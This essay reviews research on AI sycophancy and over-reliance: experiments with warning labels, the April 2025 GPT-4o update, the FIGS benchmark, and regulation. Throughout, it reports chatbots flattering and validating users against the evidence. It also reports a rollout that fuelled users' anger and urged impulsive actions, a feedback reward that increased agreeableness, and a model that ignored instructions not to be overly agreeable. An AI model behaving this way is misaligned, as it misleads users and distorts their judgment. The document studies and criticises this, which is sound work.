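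A larger experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested three ways to make 199 people think before accepting an AI's advice. One was to have them make their own decision first. Taken together, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But they had a similar drawback, because people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. That gives companies a reason not to adopt them.

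Committing first could backfire with a sycophantic AI. If the baker decides that she should leave in a month and tells the chatbot, she gives it an opinion to agree with. She would do better to write her answer down privately and then ask a question that doesn't reveal it. This follows from how sycophancy works, but neither experiment tested it, because their AIs did not adapt to the person's answer.

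### Labels, tone and warnings about flattery

A company could also change how the chatbot presents its answers without changing the answers themselves. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label significantly weakened the effect of affirmation on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. That effect was 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale. Judging from the margins of error, the experiments could have missed a weakening of about half a point, but they would probably have detected one that removed most of the effect.

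Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested explicit warnings about flattery. They had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable. One group saw no label. The others saw a permanent banner above the chat with one of three messages:

- The chatbot is an AI, not a human.
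- The chatbot is an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their willingness to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

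The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be as large as about 0.2, but even that would be only about a third of the gap between the affirming and disapproving AIs in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The result for making amends is clearer, since the strongest warning is unlikely to have increased people's willingness to do so by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

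Every participant talked to the same affirming AI, so the study can't show how much the affirmation influenced them. If affirmation changes people's judgment only slightly compared with a neutral AI, even a perfect warning would have a small effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings failed because flattery works partly by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. People may also accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

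Labels can also make a reply less comforting. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI. In the quarrel study, the plain AI label had no such effect, perhaps because participants already knew they were using a chatbot.

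### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If warnings do little, the remaining option is to change the model. A company can make a model more sycophantic without intending to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that, by the company's own account, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

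A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), explained that this update had added a reward, or training score, based on whether ChatGPT users clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, so it probably increased the sycophancy further. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

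OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

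OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up reward. But its explanation fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment.

### Less sycophancy without coldness

Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to train sycophancy out of a model. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, cite two studies in which models became sycophantic even after researchers had carefully filtered the training data. Other researchers edit the finished model. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a method that uses very little data to find and correct the neurons linked to sycophancy. The tests used benchmarks and two small models, so the results don't show how the change would affect people.

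Written instructions are easier to change, and users can add their own. Noshin and colleagues cite a study in which people said they modified the AI's instructions or asked it for alternatives. *FIGS*, a benchmark published in September 2026, shows how well instructions can work and what drawbacks they can have. In each of 500 invented scenarios, an AI plays a user who pushes for a particular answer over five messages. Another AI then grades the whole conversation on whether the assistant was sycophantic and whether it responded properly to what the user had shared.

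For example, a team lead may be frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and want the assistant to agree that the delay was deliberate. Agreeing without evidence would be sycophantic, while explaining why a missed deadline doesn't prove intent but ignoring the frustration would be cold. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that the colleague's intent is still unknown.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models with ordinary instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first. They also tested four of these models with balanced instructions, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

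| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold or distorted what the user shared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy instructions reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them all colder, five significantly. About half the cold replies were serious failures, while nearly all the remaining sycophantic replies were mild. The balanced instructions cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models without making any of them colder.

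The accuracy instructions did not make the models needlessly stubborn. In some of the benchmark's scenarios, the user produces good evidence, such as a message in which the colleague admits to causing the delay on purpose. All eight models changed their position every time they should have, with either set of instructions. The drawback of the accuracy instructions was that the models treated people worse.

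These failure rates don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version that one of the models had failed, so the benchmark is deliberately hard. They also adjusted the balanced instructions by hand to do well on the same rules that the grader used, so the instructions might help less in other conversations. No real people took part, so we don't know whether people would make better decisions or feel better supported with the balanced version.

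Models can also ignore instructions of this kind. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examined a trial in which young adults planned their careers over four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering similar questions in a survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the chatbot was instructed not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask "gently challenging" questions. It praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its messages (about a third if brief openers such as "Great" don't count) and challenged them in only 1.2%. It was better at following rules that can be checked by counting, and kept to a two-sentence limit in 72% of its replies.

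Nepal and colleagues count all praise, deserved or not, while *FIGS* counts only excessive praise, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The newer models in *FIGS* may also follow instructions better than GPT-4o did.

In the career trial, people who received more praise did not end up with better or worse outcomes, but those whom the chatbot pressed more often to make a decision ended up with more doubts about their careers. These are only correlations, and an analysis of 107 people could have missed a modest link between praise and outcomes. Still, removing the compliments but leaving the repeated demands for a decision might not have helped anyone.

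### When validation helps

A person in distress may need validation before they can use advice, and therapists validate clients deliberately. Marsha Linehan, whose work Pulipaka and colleagues cite, developed a form of psychotherapy that combines validation with efforts to change harmful behaviour. A therapist can tell a man that his anger at his brother is understandable without agreeing that he should send an insulting message.

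The experiments on AI support part of this case. People felt better supported by the sycophantic AI that Ibrahim and colleagues tested than by the neutral one, so an assistant that only corrects people could fail to give them the support they want, and someone in a crisis might stop talking to it. But three weeks with the sycophantic AI left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Neither result shows what would happen with an AI that validated feelings but not mistaken beliefs.

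Companies may find it hard to train a model to be both warm and truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that making a model warmer can make it less truthful. *FIGS* suggests that a model can combine the two better when its instructions ask for both.

### Will companies fix this themselves?

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy. Because people preferred the affirming AI, a company that trains on user ratings, or wants people to come back, has a reason to keep its model agreeable. The GPT-4o update supports this, because the users who tried it before its release seemed to like it.

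But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after many users complained. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants did not prefer the more sycophantic of two chatbots, and found no trend towards greater sycophancy in models released since 2024. Given ordinary instructions, the models in *FIGS* ranged from 26.2% sycophantic conversations for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so competition has not pushed every company towards maximum sycophancy.

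Companies may therefore have a reason to avoid extreme flattery but little reason to reduce flattery below its present level, since people in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were less satisfied with an objective assistant than with an ordinary one. If that finding holds more widely, companies would settle on the amount of flattery that users like, whether or not it is good for them.

### What the law requires

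The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or some medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or override the output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs of students, who worked side by side, made about as many errors as students working alone, but separate checks might work better.

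Vicente and Matute note that current laws don't define adequate human supervision or the skills overseers need. This matters because people in their third experiment who had read a warning about errors still got 32% of the misleading pictures wrong. The duties are also not yet in force, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They would not normally cover a general chatbot that tells the baker to resign.

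American laws on companion chatbots deal more with disclosure and self-harm than with flattery. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention procedure. The California law also requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if users could reasonably think it was human, and to remind those they know are minors to take a break every three hours. An earlier draft of the bill would have restricted features that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but lawmakers removed that provision.

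The plain AI label in the quarrel study resembles these disclosures, and it changed neither people's trust nor their judgment. The laws may still be useful, because a reminder to take a break might shorten conversations, which the study did not test, and the suicide-prevention rules have a different purpose.

Regulators have also raised dependence and flattery with AI companies. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for safety tests and independent audits. The same month, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid providers of humanlike AI from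 making user dependence a design goal. None of these actions by itself requires companies to make their models less sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. A test that measured only sycophancy would miss other failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have scored much better on such a test when given the accuracy instructions, but with those instructions it failed to respond properly to what users had shared in two-fifths of the relevant conversations.
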